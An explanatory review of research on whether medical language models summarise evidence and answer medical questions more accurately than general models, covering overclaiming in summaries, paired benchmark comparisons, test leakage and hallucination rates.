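A summary of research has to convey how far readers can trust the findings. In MedEvidence, the models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect". They rarely chose that option and often confused it with "no difference", which means something else. If a trial finds that one group had 0.96 times as many infections as the other, and the plausible range is 0.95 to 0.97, the groups are nearly the same. With a range of 0.7 to 1.3, the effect is uncertain, because the treatment might prevent almost a third of infections or cause almost a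 third more.

One question from the COVID-19 pandemic shows how the models went wrong. It concerns people who had been in contact with a case at school, some of whom took daily tests and kept attending while others isolated for ten days. The question is whether the rate of any PCR-confirmed infection was higher, lower or the same with daily testing. The only source is one trial, whose full text was available to the models.

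The Cochrane reviewers judged the effect uncertain. Many PCR results for staff were missing, with data available for 76% of the schools that used isolation and 83% of those that used daily testing. The range of plausible effects was also wide and included no effect. All 24 models got the question wrong. DeepSeek V3's answer was "no difference", based on a ratio of 0.96 between the groups, but that ratio covered only infections with symptoms and the question was about all infections. The answer also didn't mention the missing tests or the result's imprecision.

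This error would be hard to catch by checking one claim at a time. The trial reported a ratio of 0.96 and found no significant difference in infections with symptoms, so both statements are faithful to the paper. The unsupported claim is the conclusion drawn from them, that there was no difference in infections overall.

Another question that every model got wrong concerned a trial of methylphenidate, a stimulant, for fatigue in Parkinson's disease. The paper reported a significant improvement in the patients who took the drug and a smaller, non-significant one in those who took a placebo. DeepSeek V3 concluded that the drug reduced fatigue, but the reviewers compared the two improvements directly and found no difference. Again, the model had repeated the paper's results correctly but drawn a conclusion that they did not justify.

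DeepSeek V3 was not always overconfident. Asked whether closing a hole in the heart prevents more strokes than drugs do, it answered "uncertain effect" because some secondary analyses in one trial favoured closure, although the reviewers had found no difference. On a question about feeding newborn babies, it was the only one of the 24 models to choose "uncertain effect" correctly, citing a trial with only 87 infants and two cases of the disease in question. Tang and colleagues also found summaries that overstated certainty and others that understated it. In one example, a review had moderate-certainty evidence that a procedure on narrowed brain arteries raises the short-term risk of stroke and death. The model's summary presented this evidence as low quality, which understates the warning and could be as harmful as overstating a benefit.

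Polzak and colleagues tried to correct the problem with a more detailed prompt, instructing the models to note each study's design and population and to grade its evidence. This helped the five weakest models, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20 points. Models still did worse on questions with weaker evidence.

They also report that DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of questions when every source agreed with the reviewers' answer, but on only 41% when none did. This gap probably exaggerates the difficulty of conflicting evidence. The researchers decided whether a source agreed by asking DeepSeek V3 to answer the question from that source alone, so the first group contained questions it already tended to get right. Conflict between studies is also not the only obstacle, since no model reached 60% accuracy even on questions with a single source.

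The benchmark also counts the reviewers' verdict as the only correct answer, although another group of experts might sometimes judge the same trial differently. The models are at least a year and a half old, so 62.4% is not an estimate of what the best models of late 2026 would score.

Ha and colleagues also reversed the factual claims in every abstract and asked the models for a conclusion as before. All the models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, wrote a coherent conclusion from the reversed claims. MedGemma scored 1.00 and Gemma 0.98, so medical training did not help MedGemma detect that the abstracts contradicted what it had learned.

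Strictly, these conclusions were faithful to the abstracts but not factual. A user who wants an exact summary might prefer this behaviour, but one who relies on the model to spot a mistaken or fraudulent study would not. BERTScore, the automatic measure of similar meaning, did not distinguish the genuine abstracts from the reversed ones, as MedGemma's conclusions scored 0.840 on the former and 0.843 on the latter.

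### Conclusions broader than the study

General models also overclaim when they summarise a single paper. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten general models. They classed a conclusion as generalised if it made an unquantified statement about a whole category of people or things, used the present tense for a result, or recommended an action. They compared the summaries with the original texts, some of which also contained such conclusions.

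One of their examples concerns dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The original abstract concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. It also specified most of their other treatment. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease, omitting the dose, the length of the trial and the comparison with placebo.

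The table shows the percentage of texts with a generalised conclusion for 100 abstracts from medical journals. The second request added an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
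| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely in every model given this instruction except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts in how often they generalised. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, from 0.7 to zero cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries from three of the systems (GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek) with expert summaries of the same 100 medical articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries.

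These figures probably overstate how often a reader would be misled, although the dulaglutide summary is a real overclaim. A change from "bariatric surgery was associated with" fewer cancers to "is associated with" counts as an overgeneralisation, but few doctors would act differently because of it. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the results by type for the four oldest models, and in every condition the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that changed from past to present tense. With the plain request, those models added a recommendation in only 1.5% to 3% of summaries, and each removed recommendations more often than it added them. The results are therefore not comparable with the 9.6% rate of unsupported facts that Stenzl and colleagues found in summaries of cancer abstracts.

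Peters and Chin-Yee did not test any medical models, so their study cannot show whether adaptation increases or reduces overclaiming. They suspect that models learn to overgeneralise when developers tune them on human ratings, because raters may prefer confident, widely applicable answers to careful ones. If so, training on more medical papers will not fix the problem, since it does not come from a lack of medical knowledge. Fine-tuning on the conclusions of Cochrane reviewers is more likely to help, because the reviewers often write that the evidence is weak or missing. After fine-tuning, LongT5 wrote such a conclusion in the case of the newborn babies, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often their fine-tuned models expressed the same degree of certainty as the reviewers.

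## Do medical models answer medical questions better than the general models they came from?

Most medical models from 2023 and 2024 answered medical questions no better than their base models when researchers compared them fairly. Google's MedGemma, from 2025, is the best-supported exception.

This matters because the main reason to expect a medical model to make up fewer facts, at least when it answers from memory, is that it knows more medicine.

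### What an exam score measures

Most comparisons use multiple-choice tests. The common ones are MedQA (American licensing exams), MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams), PubMedQA (yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts) and the medical subjects of MMLU, a general knowledge test.

These multiple-choice scores are only indirect evidence about unsupported claims. The right answer is always on the list, so the model never has to write its own claim or say that it can't answer. Guessing also raises the score. With four options per question, a model that can answer 60% of the questions and guesses the rest will score about 70%. If it guessed as often in a written answer, many of those guesses would be false statements.

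Exams are also a poor test of whether a model makes claims its source doesn't support. Hou, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks* that general models had improved at clinical reasoning questions but still had trouble summarising text dense with evidence.

A model can also become fluent in medical language without learning the facts. *MedLLM* (2026) describes the medical training of a model with under a billion weights. The model's perplexity on medical text, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, fell by about half over 1.26 billion tokens. Its accuracy on MedMCQA rose only from 26.5% to 26.7%, when guessing would give 25%. A larger model may have more room for facts, so this result may not apply to the models that hospitals would use.

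### Ten medical models and their base models

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) provides the most careful paired comparisons. It compares seven medical language models with their base models on 13 exam-style datasets. The models in each pair have the same size and design, so they differ only in the medical training.

Small details of a prompt can change a model's score, so the researchers chose a prompt for each model. They tried all 110 combinations of 11 formats and 10 sets of three worked examples on questions outside the test, and kept the combination that scored best. Where a medical model's developers recommended a format, the researchers used it and varied only the examples.

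They then used a method called the bootstrap to check whether each difference in accuracy could be due to chance. They drew questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, until they had a new test of the same size, and calculated the difference in accuracy between the two models on it. They repeated this 10,000 times. If the middle 95% of the differences were all above zero, they counted the result as a win for the medical model. If those were all below zero, they counted it as a loss, and otherwise as a tie.

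With three examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%.

| Medical model | Base model | Won (%) | Tied (%) | Lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM 70B | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 30.8 | 69.2 | 0 |
| Meditron 70B | Llama 2 70B | 0 | 69.2 | 30.8 |
| Clinical-Camel 70B | Llama 2 70B | 0 | 63.6 | 36.4 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | Llama 3 8B | 7.7 | 61.5 | 30.8 |
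| Meditron 7B | Llama 2 7B | 0 | 23.1 | 76.9 |
| BioMistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | 46.2 | 53.8 | 0 |
| BioMedGPT-LM 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0 | 7.7 | 92.3 |

The medical models won 11 of 89 comparisons with the general models they came from and lost 34. If medical training had made no difference to any model, chance would have produced about two wins and two losses. BioMistral was the only medical model that won more often than it lost both with and without examples, but its accuracy was fairly low.

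A tie does not prove that two models are equally good, because some of the tests are short. If two similar models disagree about a share d of n questions, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is roughly

√(d / n)

The MMLU anatomy test has 135 questions. If the models disagree on a fifth of them, the standard error of the difference in their scores is 3.8 points, so a real advantage of five points would usually count as a tie. On MedMCQA, which has 4,183 test questions, a difference of about 1.4 points would count as a win at the same rate of disagreement.

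As in MedEvidence, many of the losses were due to answer format, because the model's text had to match exactly one of the options. When Jeong and colleagues repeated the test with output restricted to an option letter, the share of losses fell from 38.2% to about 15%, while the share of wins stayed near 11%. These results are good evidence that medical training added little usable knowledge, but weaker evidence that it destroyed knowledge the models already had.

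In 2025, Jeong and colleagues extended the study by adding three versions of Med42, for a total of ten medical models, and questions about clinical notes. With three examples in the prompt, the medical models won 26.7% of these comparisons, tied 16.7% and lost 56.7%. When the models could output only an option letter, they won 33.3% and lost 43.3%.

These figures cover only three tasks, because most notes were too long to fit in a prompt alongside examples. None of the three required the model to read a whole record. One was to decide whether a statement follows from a sentence in a note, and the other two were to work out what an abbreviation stands for.

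Jeong and colleagues tested the models on longer notes without giving them examples in the prompt. On questions about whether a patient had asthma, diabetes, obesity or heart disease, Med42-v1 and Clinical-Camel beat their base model, Llama 2 70B, by 20 points or more. But the original Llama 2 had no training in following instructions, and the researchers warn that it may not have answered properly without examples to copy. Med42-v1 had the more consistent advantage over Llama 2. On the three tasks with examples, it won two and lost none, while Clinical-Camel won none and lost two.

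Finally, they used LoRA to fine-tune every model on each task's own training questions. On the knowledge exams, the medical models then beat the general models in 53.8% of comparisons and lost none, but the average gain was only 1.6 percentage points. On clinical notes, 90.7% of comparisons were ties. Medical training had evidently left some useful knowledge in the models. Gains tended to be less common in models made from Llama 3 than in those made from Llama 2.

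### How a shared prompt can create a gain

Weak comparisons may explain why so many papers report that medical training helps when it seems to add so little. Jeong and colleagues looked at the seven papers that introduced the medical models. Three did not compare the new model with its base model, and none tested whether the differences were statistically significant.

They then reproduced these weaker methods with the same models and test questions. They chose the best prompt for the medical model, gave the same prompt to its base model, and counted any lead in accuracy as a win. On the knowledge exams without worked examples, the medical models' share of wins rose from 9.0% to 74.2%. (The 2024 paper averages the results by model and gives 9.4% and 70.5%.) On clinical notes, it rose from 28.0% to 60.0%.

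Dropping the significance test explains part of this rise. In the fair comparison, 56.2% of the exam results were ties. Without the test, almost every tie becomes a win for one model or the other. If the medical models had won half of those ties, their share of wins would have been about 37%.

The shared prompt probably explains much of the rest. With the significance test still in place, sharing a prompt raised Clinical-Camel's win rate from 0% to 54.5% and cut its loss rate from 36.4% to zero. Apart from their examples, the best prompts for the two models sometimes differed very little. In one test, Clinical-Camel did best with the word "Question" between asterisks and followed by an equals sign, while Llama 2 did best with three hash signs before the word and a colon after it.

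### Clinical cases and practical tasks

Exam questions have been online for years, so models may have been trained on them. In *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024) looked for material that the medical models were less likely to have been trained on. They used 140 multiple-choice cases from the medical journal *JAMA* and 347 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*). The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the medical model's score first.

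| Medical model | General model | *JAMA* cases | *NEJM* cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM 70B | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 66.4 / 65.0 | 74.1 / 74.6 |
| Med42 70B | Llama 2 70B Chat | 52.9 / 45.7 | 56.5 / 43.5 |
| Clinical-Camel 70B | Llama 2 70B Chat | 49.3 / 45.7 | 38.9 / 43.5 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 17.9 / 57.1 | 30.0 / 64.3 |
| JSL-MedMNX 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 53.6 / 52.1 | 46.7 / 46.4 |
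| BioMistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 27.9 / 52.1 | 37.2 / 46.4 |
| Meditron 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | 12.9 / 44.3 | 4.9 / 26.8 |

The large medical models roughly matched or beat the general ones, while most of the small medical models did much worse. Dorfner and colleagues suggest that small models lose more of what they learned earlier because the same amount of medical text changes them more.

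However, several of these pairs do not compare a medical model with the exact model it came from. According to the list of base models in Jeong and colleagues, OpenBioLLM 8B and Meditron 7B came from versions of Llama without instruction tuning, and BioMistral came from an earlier version of Mistral. The general models in the table therefore had extra training in answering questions. Some of the low scores must also reflect unusable answers, since Meditron's 4.9% is far below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The table does compare OpenBioLLM 70B with the model it came from, and their scores are nearly equal.

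Med42's lead of 13 points on the *NEJM* cases is too large to be chance. Med42 was trained on questions and answers rather than papers, which may have taught it to reason through cases or just to answer in the expected form.

Dorfner and colleagues also tested practical tasks, such as listing a patient's current problems from parts of a clinical note. On that task, Llama 3 70B scored 25.4 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, and its medical counterpart, OpenBioLLM 70B, scored 12.1. The 8B versions scored 22.7 and 10.8. Dorfner and colleagues write that every medical model did worse than its general counterpart on this task, but in their table Med42 beat Llama 2 70B Chat by 19.7 to 14.4. Med42 scored lower than Llama 2 70B Chat on shortening patients' questions, with 29.3 against 34.9.

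OpenBioLLM 70B matched its base model on cases but got less than half the base model's ROUGE score on a summarising task. A good result on medical questions therefore does not guarantee a good summary, though the low ROUGE score does not show that OpenBioLLM made more things up.

### When test questions leak into training

Test data leaks when a model trains on questions that researchers later use to test it. The model can then recall the answers without understanding the medicine. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60% of new questions and has memorised the answers to a tenth of the test. It will score 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 100%, or 64%. This four-point gain is larger than the average gain Jeong and colleagues found after fine-tuning.

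Comparing a medical model with the general model it came from removes some of this problem, because both were trained on any leaked questions in the general model's original training text. But leaked questions in the added medical text help only the medical model.

Developers can also legitimately train on questions from the same exam that are not in the test, but the result then partly measures exam practice. Jeong and colleagues left Med42 out of the knowledge comparisons because its training included several of the exams, and they excluded Clinical-Camel from the MedQA comparison. They could not check OpenBioLLM because its developers have not disclosed its training data.

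Dorfner and colleagues describe a less obvious form of leakage, in which developers test many versions of a model on MedQA and release the one that scores best. This selects for success on MedQA even if the model never trains on the test questions. OpenBioLLM 8B scored 59.0% on MedQA, according to its developers, but got only 30.0% of the *NEJM* cases right. Leakage or exam practice could explain the gap, but so could trouble with the answer format.

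Recent models may also have seen some of the journal cases during training, since Dorfner and colleagues acknowledge that the cases were freely available online.

### Me-LLaMA

Xie and colleagues make the most detailed case for medical training. They compared Me-LLaMA with its base model, Llama 2. The table shows accuracy on MedQA for the 70-billion-weight versions.

| Version | Llama 2 (%) | Me-LLaMA (%) |
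|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 0.5 | 28.1 |
| Chat version | 37.6 | 52.3 |
| Fine-tuned on the exam's training questions | 59.8 | 62.3 |

The 27.6-point gap in the top row does not measure medical knowledge, because a score of 0.5% on a multiple-choice exam means that Llama 2 hardly ever gave a valid answer. Xie and colleagues nonetheless cite comparisons like this one as evidence that continued pretraining helps. When both models had learned the format through fine-tuning, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. That is close to the 1.6 points in Jeong and colleagues' study, and a lead of 2.5 points on 1,273 questions is about the largest that chance could plausibly produce.

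Better prompts can also raise a general model's score a lot. *OpenMedLM* (Maharjan, Garikipati and colleagues, 2024) gave Llama 2 70B examples similar to each question, with the reasoning written out, and took a majority vote over several answers. The model's accuracy on the four-option version of MedQA rose from 46.4% to 67.2% without any medical training. Meditron 70B, also built on Llama 2 70B, scored 70.2% with voting but with randomly chosen examples, so it might also have gained from examples similar to each question.

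Some of Me-LLaMA's gains are harder to dismiss. After fine-tuning, the 70B version scored 0.566 on BioNLI, while Llama 2 scored 0.447. BioNLI tests whether one biomedical statement follows from another, which is close to checking whether a source supports a claim. Me-LLaMA's chat version also diagnosed significantly more of 70 difficult *NEJM* cases correctly than Llama 2's did. The cases date from 2021 and 2022, so they cannot have been among the papers used in Me-LLaMA's continued pretraining, which came from a collection compiled in 2020.

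The results on hospital records are less reliable because Me-LLaMA was trained on notes from the MIMIC databases, which are also the source of two of the test sets, MedNLI and MIMIC-CXR. Li and colleagues had already found that Me-LLaMA could reproduce passages of such notes. On summarising MIMIC-CXR radiology reports, the chat version of Me-LLaMA 70B scored 0.418 on ROUGE-L against 0.131 for Llama 2. Fine-tuning both models on the task narrowed the gap, with scores of 0.476 and 0.440. Most of the original lead therefore seems to come from matching the usual form of these summaries.

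### ChatDoctor and "contextual reliability"

*Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Santhosh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compares ChatDoctor, a small medical model from 2023, with four general models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It concludes that medical models such as ChatDoctor are better at "contextual reliability", that is, producing medically accurate text that preserves the source's meaning.

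The conclusion is based on automatic scores for summaries of synthetic clinical notes. ChatDoctor had the highest BERTScore, at 0.222, barely above Gemini's 0.220. The paper also describes all the summaries as free of hallucinations, but none of its measures checks a summary against the note, and no clinician reviewed the output.

The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of medical training, because ChatDoctor is based on a much earlier Llama model than Llama 3.1. ChatDoctor's reported accuracy on the MedMCQA exam questions is 81.4%, well above the 76.1% for GPT-4o and level with the 81.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). Such a high score for a model of ChatDoctor's size and age suggests leaked questions, an easier sample or a scoring error.

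### MedGemma and Gemma

The *MedGemma Technical Report* offers better evidence because it compares MedGemma with its base model, Gemma 3, and includes a test, MedXpertQA, that Google did not use at any stage of development.

| Test | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 64.4 | 50.7 | 87.7 | 74.9 |
| MedMCQA | 55.7 | 45.4 | 74.2 | 62.6 |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 71.3 | 69.8 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
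| MedXpertQA (text only) | 14.2 | 11.6 | 25.7 | 15.7 |

The larger MedGemma's 10-point lead on MedXpertQA is the strongest sign here that medical training can add knowledge that carries over to new questions. Google trained it on medical text with a large general model as its teacher, rather than continuing its pretraining on medical papers. This may help explain why it did better than earlier medical models.

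The comparison still gives MedGemma one advantage. On MedQA and the other familiar exams, the 27B version used test-time scaling (extra computation while answering), which the report does not list for Gemma. The table for the 4B models does not mention test-time scaling. At that size, MedGemma led Gemma by 13.7 points on MedQA but only 2.6 on the much harder MedXpertQA.

In the independent test by Ha and colleagues, MedGemma outscored Gemma when both wrote research conclusions from memory, which also suggests that it has more medical knowledge. But Qwen3 8B, a general model less than a third of the size, scored 2.27 out of 5 in that test, slightly above MedGemma's 2.17. A hospital could therefore have gained as much over Gemma by choosing a different general model.

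MedGemma also does not outperform its general counterpart, Gemma 3, on every task. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) includes Google's own test on laboratory reports, in which MedGemma 1 27B scored 69 out of 100 and Gemma 3 27B scored 89. The original 4B MedGemma scored 85, slightly above its general counterpart's 83.

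## Do medical models make fewer unsupported claims than general models?

Medical models hallucinate more than the best general models, but MedGemma, the medical model with the most direct evidence, seems to hallucinate slightly less than the general model it is based on. Both findings can be true because the best general models are usually newer and larger than the medical ones. Similar models tuned on scientific papers mostly did worse than their base models, especially at citing publications that exist.

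### Seven general models and four medical ones

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, tested seven general models and four medical ones on seven tasks that involved medical reasoning or finding biomedical information. The median share of answers without hallucinations was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. The comparison did not pair each medical model with a general counterpart.

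The researchers compared the two groups with the Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the models' ranks. It compares every general model with every medical one, here 7 × 4 = 28 pairs, and counts the pairs in which the general model ranks higher. This count, called U, was 27. If there were no ties, the only exception was the pair in which the best medical model ranked above the weakest general model.

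Chance is an unlikely explanation. Four medical models can be placed among eleven ranks in 330 ways, all equally likely if the groups were equivalent. Two of these give a U of 27 or 28, and two more are just as lopsided in favour of the medical models. The probability of a result this lopsided is therefore 4/330, or 0.012, which matches the p value in the paper.

The reported effect size does not match. It is a rank-biserial correlation, which converts U to a scale from −1 to 1:

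r = 1 − 2U / (n₁ × n₂)

n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of models in the two groups, and a negative value shows only which group came first. A U of 27 gives 1 − 54/28, or −0.93. Kim and colleagues report −0.64, which corresponds to about 23 wins out of 28. With 23 wins, the p value would be about 0.11, which is not significant. Since the reported p value fits a U of 27, the mistake is probably in the effect size, and the groups were probably further apart than −0.64 suggests.

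Kim and colleagues conclude that safety comes from the reasoning ability and broad knowledge a model gains in large-scale pretraining, not from narrow specialisation. The nearly perfect separation between their general and medical models does not establish this, because the groups also differ in size and age. The general models include Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large commercial model from 2025. The medical models include MedGemma, whose largest version has 27 billion weights. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, also tested Meditron and Med-Alpaca, both from 2023. In that version, recent models resisted hallucination well from the start, while older ones, including the medical models, often started with low resistance. Age alone could produce much of this pattern.

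The scores also cover more than invented facts. The March version defines a medical hallucination as any misleading model-generated medical content. It used the Med-HALT question set, on which Zhong and colleagues saw a fine-tuned model's score fall. A score of 51.3% therefore does not mean that half the statements in a medical model's summary would be false.

Prompting experiments compare a model with itself, so differences in size and age don't affect the results. Kim and colleagues used chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. It significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons, after correcting for the large number of tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of hallucination-free answers rose from 87.6% to over 97%. MedGemma's scores ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%. In the March version, letting models search for information also helped,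 but less so when a model had difficulty reconciling the search results with what it had learned in training.

Physicians then audited the remaining hallucinations and traced 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, rather than to missing knowledge. If that is right, further training on medical facts would address only a minority of the errors. The March version describes such an audit, in which models received case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and had to put the events in order, interpret laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. Physicians highlighted each hallucinated passage, such as an "irregular pulse" wrongly listed among a patient's emergency department findings, and gave it a type and a risk level from 0 (no risk) to 5 (catastrophic).

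Reasoning errors are more likely to dominate in these tasks than in answers from memory, because the case report supplies most of the facts.

### Science-tuned models and their base models

In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including seven that developers had tuned on scientific text. They compared each of the seven with the general model it came from. The seven are scientific rather than medical models, but developers adapt both kinds in similar ways and for similar reasons.

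The SciFactCheck benchmark has 2,500 prompts, 500 from each of five broad fields. Each prompt is about one scientific concept, and most of the concepts come from highly cited review papers. Each model wrote a paragraph of about 200 words, with no source in the prompt, and then listed references.

The researchers looked for unverifiable claims, overclaims and attribution errors. An unverifiable claim is one that no trustworthy source supports. To find these, they used OpenFActScore, which compares each claim with the full text of the review paper, and VeriScore, which compares each claim with web search results. No existing tool detects overclaims directly, so they measured how certain the wording sounded and the probability the model assigned to its own words. An attribution error is a reference to a publication that does not exist or that the model misrepresents.

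For attribution, they devised a score called CiteVal. If a model gives n references and v of them match a real publication, its precision is v/n. Its recall is v/5, up to a maximum of 1, because the median response had five references. CiteVal combines the two:

CiteVal = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that gives four references, two of them real, has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.4 and a score of 0.44. The recall term stops a model from scoring well by giving a single safe reference.

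| Science-tuned model | Base model | OpenFActScore, base | OpenFActScore, tuned | CiteVal, base | CiteVal, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciTulu 7B | Tulu 2 7B | 0.627 | 0.632 | 0.059 | 0.013 |
| SciTulu 70B | Tulu 2 70B | 0.656 | 0.655 | 0.300 | 0.177 |
| OpenScholar 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.650 | 0.628 | 0.400 | 0.327 |
| SciLitLLM1.5 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.652 | 0.598 | 0.250 | 0.212 |
| SciLitLLM1.5 14B | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.667 | 0.604 | 0.323 | 0.278 |
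| S1-Base 8B | Qwen3 8B | 0.671 | 0.605 | 0.274 | 0.164 |
| S1-Base 32B | Qwen3 32B | 0.660 | 0.608 | 0.373 | 0.231 |

The score for valid citations fell in all seven pairs. This is the study's most reliable result, because CiteVal agreed with a manual check on 90% of 115 references. However, CiteVal tests only whether a publication with the cited title exists, not whether it supports the paragraph. Of the 35 real references, 25 were relevant to the topic.

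The results for factual claims are mixed. After tuning, OpenFActScore fell by 0.05 to 0.07 in the four pairs built on Qwen models and by 0.02 for OpenScholar, and it hardly changed for either size of SciTulu. The researchers calculated VeriScore for only three pairs. It rose from 0.604 to 0.629 for OpenScholar, fell from 0.594 to 0.549 for the smaller SciLitLLM, and was nearly unchanged for the larger SciTulu (0.662 to 0.653). OpenScholar searches for papers before it answers, which may explain its gain in VeriScore.

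Even the clearer drops in OpenFActScore are weak evidence that a model makes more false claims. The tool counts a true statement as unsupported if the review paper does not mention it. When human annotators judged a sample of claims, their agreement with OpenFActScore was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.05. Agreement with VeriScore was higher, at 0.27, but the annotators had worked mainly from the same search results as VeriScore. The annotators agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.30.

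Abu Ahmad and colleagues report that science-tuned models were less reliable in all five fields, including life sciences, the field closest to medicine. Life sciences had the highest VeriScore and the highest annotator agreement on whether a claim was factual (kappa = 0.57). The researchers warn against reading much into differences between fields, because the quality of the available evidence varies so much.

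### Confident wording and low probabilities

As a group, the science-tuned models wrote more assertively than the general models but assigned lower probabilities to their own words. Abu Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the models pick up the confident style of scientific papers without the knowledge behind it. This combination would make the tone of an answer a worse guide to its reliability for readers.

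Both differences are small. The median score for certainty of wording, on a scale from 1 to 6, was 4.87 for the science-tuned models and 4.84 for the general ones. The median log probability per token was −0.154 for the science-tuned models and −0.125 for the general ones, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 86% and 88%. Two Llama 2 chat models in the general group widen the gap in probability because they assign unusually high probabilities to their own words.

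Some individual pairs did not match the group averages. Wording became more assertive in five of the seven pairs. Probabilities fell in all four pairs with 7 or 8 billion weights but rose in all three larger pairs. Only SciTulu 7B, OpenScholar 8B and S1-Base 8B showed both changes the researchers describe, more assertive wording and lower probabilities. The mismatch between tone and probability may therefore mainly affect small models. Probability is also an imperfect measure of doubt about facts, because a model assigns a low probability to any one word when several phrasings would do equally well.

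### How size and age distort a comparison

SciFactCheck also shows how badly an unpaired comparison can mislead. Two general models of nearly the same size, Llama 2 7B (a chat model from 2023) and Llama 3.1 8B (from 2024), scored 0.173 and 0.400 on CiteVal. This difference of 0.227 is larger than the loss in any of the seven pairs.

OpenScholar scored 0.327 for valid citations, down from 0.400 for its base model. If researchers had compared it with Llama 2 instead, they would have concluded that scientific tuning nearly doubles the score. The study by Kim and colleagues may contain the reverse error, making older medical models look worse than they should by comparing them with newer general models.

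Model size also matters, though less consistently. Models with more than 8 billion weights had a median VeriScore of 0.686, compared with 0.611 for smaller ones. The larger models also had better citations, but OpenFActScore hardly differed between the two groups.

Paired comparisons remove these differences but leave others. Abu Ahmad and colleagues point out that the developers of the science-tuned models used different texts, proportions and training methods. The results show what typical scientific tuning did to these models, and better tuning might do less harm or even help.

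### MedGemma and Gemma 3

MedGemma is the best test of whether a better recipe exists, because several groups have compared it with its base model, Gemma 3.

*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, most of them from 2025. The two medical models, MedGemma 27B and HuatuoGPT-o1 70B, hallucinated on an average of 64% of prompts, and the general models on 67%. The rates are high because the researchers chose 131 prompts that had already made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hallucinate, so these rates don't show how often the models would hallucinate in everyday use.

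This first comparison is not paired, and a gap of three percentage points amounts to about four prompts. But the average for general models combines two very different groups. The nine models that Pan and colleagues class as proprietary averaged 62.6%, and the six they class as open-source averaged 72.5%. Both medical models are in the open-source group. The average for the other four can be worked out:

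(6 × 72.5 − 2 × 64) / 4 = 76.75

The medical models therefore hallucinated on about 13 percentage points fewer prompts than the other open models, and on slightly more than the proprietary ones. For a hospital that has to run an open model on its own computers, the comparison with other open models is more useful. But it doesn't pair each medical model with its own base model, so MedGemma's lower hallucination rate than similarly sized models (65.1%, against 77.4% for Qwen3-32B) could come from its base model rather than its medical training.

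Pan and colleagues also made a paired comparison, and report that MedGemma did significantly better than Gemma 3 in all seven of their categories of hallucination. These include false medical facts, faulty reasoning, invented references, unsafe advice and distortion of the material in the prompt, but also failure to follow instructions, which is not an unsupported claim. Significance in every category is a strong claim for a test of 131 prompts, because when about one answer in ten contains a given error, a difference of less than about seven percentage points could easily be chance.

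An automatic detector made these judgements. In it, GPT-4o coordinates seven copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, each responsible for one category. The detector was right on 81.9% of 260 answers with known labels. GPT-4o and o3 were also among the models tested, so the detector may have been lenient towards OpenAI's models, which would disadvantage MedGemma and Gemma 3 alike.

A detector that makes mistakes also distorts the rates. If it catches a share s of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags a share f of sound ones, the corrected rate is

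(measured rate − f) / (s − f)

Here s is 83.2%, and the detector's accuracy implies that f is about 19%. The measured average across all 15 models is 66.6%, or 74% after correction with the formula. Pan and colleagues also report an overall average of 74%, so the figures of 64% and 67% are apparently uncorrected. Correcting them would widen the gap between medical and general models from three points to nearly five.

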